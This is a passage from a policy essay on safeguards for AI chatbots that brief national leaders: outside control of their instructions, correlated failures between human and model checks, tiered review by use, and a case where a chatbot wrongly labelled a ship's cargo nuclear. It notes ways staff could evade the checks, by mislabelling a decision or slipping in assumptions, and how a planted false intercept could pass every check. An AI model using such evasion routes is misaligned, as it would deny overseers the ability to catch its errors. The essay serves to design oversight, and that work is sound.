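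### Who controls the instructions?

The leader's staff should not be able to make the system more agreeable. An outside body could have sole control over its standing instructions, the documents it searches and the rules for its alerts. The leader could still ask it anything. Before approving a new version, the body would ask it the same questions while posing as fictional leaders with different opinions. The version would fail if its estimate of the chance of mobilisation rose from 40% to 60% only because a leader expected war.

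Economic forecasting offers some evidence that this kind of separation works. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries and found that, on average, they were too optimistic about growth and budgets. Chile avoided this bias. Its budgets depended on estimates of the long-run copper price and the economy's underlying growth, and it had independent panels of experts make them. But Chile is only one country, and growth is easier to measure than a foreign leader's intentions.

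The outside body's job should be narrow, because elected leaders could fairly object to letting unelected experts decide what they hear. The leader would choose the subjects and could ask for policy advice, while the body would protect how the system selects evidence and states probabilities. Aman similarly kept its recommendations separate from the intelligence picture when it began to recommend policies.

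The body would need real power, because concerns alone may be overridden. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had reportedly let xAI into classified systems despite concerns from several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. A president might also dismiss the body's head. A leader can bias an answer without changing the standing instructions by typing "assume that they're bluffing", so the system should print any such assumption above its answer.

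### When two checks trust the same source

Two checks can be much weaker together than they look. Suppose that a human officer and a second model each miss 20% of errors. If they miss different errors at random, the share that gets past both is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose that 10% of errors come from a source that both of them trust, such as an official database, and that all of those get through. The other 90% still face two independent checks:

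(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.04) = 0.136, or 13.6%

More than three times as many errors now get through. Adding a third check that relies on the same source would reduce the figure only to 10.7%. A check that only tested that source, and caught half of its errors, would reduce it to 8.6%. A government that can add only one more check should therefore use it to test the evidence that the other checks rely on.

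An agency's data was apparently a source of this kind in Minab. Beliefs can have the same effect. The Hoover Institution attributes Israel's surprise in 2023 to mistaken ideas that both elected and unelected officials had held for years. A new committee of such officials would probably have shared the mistake.

### How much checking is too much?

If a government applied every safeguard to every answer, it would rebuild the slow process that the direct channel was supposed to bypass. In an example with invented units of harm, one assessment in ten is wrong, each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it, and the delay from each check does 0.1 units of harm.

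| Harm from acting on a wrong assessment | Harm the first check prevents, on average | Second check | Third check | Checks worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.003 | None |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.03 | Two |
| 100 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.32 | Three |

Delay does more harm in a crisis. If the delay from each check did 0.5 units of harm instead of 0.1, only one check would be worthwhile in the middle row and two in the bottom row. The table also overstates the value of later checks because it assumes that the checks make independent mistakes.

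Anyone who can stop an assessment can filter what the leader reads as well as delay it. Suppose that three offices must approve a correct but unwelcome warning, and that each would independently block it one time in five. The warning would reach the leader only 51% of the time. If the offices could only attach objections, it would always arrive. Reviewers should therefore be able to comment on assessments but block only actions.

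Some people would accept much more delay. The three senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when the product could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed country. They are right to worry most about those cases. But no check catches everything, and an agency that took the standard literally could never use AI. Advocates of speed have a better case when the question is routine, because a wrong answer does little damage and someone can correct it the next day.

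It makes most sense to match the checks to what the leader is going to do with the assessment.

| Use of the assessment | When the leader reads it | Before anyone acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | Labels | No further check | Staff review a random sample |
| Diplomacy or a public accusation | Labels and the second model's answer | Agencies have two hours to object | Staff score every claim |
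| Use of force | Labels and the second model's answer, without waiting for the agencies | Agencies can object, and an officer checks the original evidence | Staff score every claim and an inspector reads the log |

Review after delivery works for background reading because common errors soon show up. If 4% of answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is likely to miss rare errors. If only one of 1,000 answers is badly wrong, staff who sample 5% of them have a 5% chance of finding it.

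The answer to a harmless question can also become dangerous later. A minister may ask on Monday whether an army usually exercises in spring, then use the answer on Thursday to dismiss a warning. The stricter checks should apply as soon as anyone relies on an old answer for a more serious decision. The leader's staff could still evade these checks by describing a military decision as background reading, which is another reason to keep the log outside their control.

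### The Chinese ship with every check in place

Under this design, the report about the Chinese ship would probably have gone no further than a request for more information. When the chatbot concluded that the cargo was nuclear, the software would have looked for a document that said so. If neither the manifest nor the intercepts did, it would have marked the claim as an inference, and the analyst might have stopped there.

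An analyst in a hurry might still have sent the report. A second model with the same manifest and intercepts could then have proposed an ordinary use for the cargo. The report would also have gone at once to agencies with specialists in nuclear equipment, who would have had two hours to object. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in that time, so the navy could have followed it while the specialists reviewed the report.

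The surest point to stop would have been before the aircraft took off. An officer who had no part in the report would have had to find the line in the manifest that supported the nuclear claim. Officials did make a similar check, but only at the last moment. The rule would have required it earlier.

The rule would have to cover military commands as well as intelligence agencies. Schuler notes that they have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

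The other safeguards would have mattered less that day. Nobody has suggested that anyone tuned the chatbot to please a commander, so outside control of its instructions would probably have changed nothing. Published scores might have made the analyst more cautious if the system had a poor record on cargo. The log would have shown investigators exactly what the analyst asked and which documents the chatbot used.

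The design could still have failed. If the analyst had retyped the claim without its label and a commander had waived the check because the ship was nearing port, the boarding might have gone ahead. A deliberately false intercept would have been even harder to catch, because the chatbot, the second model and the officer might all have treated it as true.
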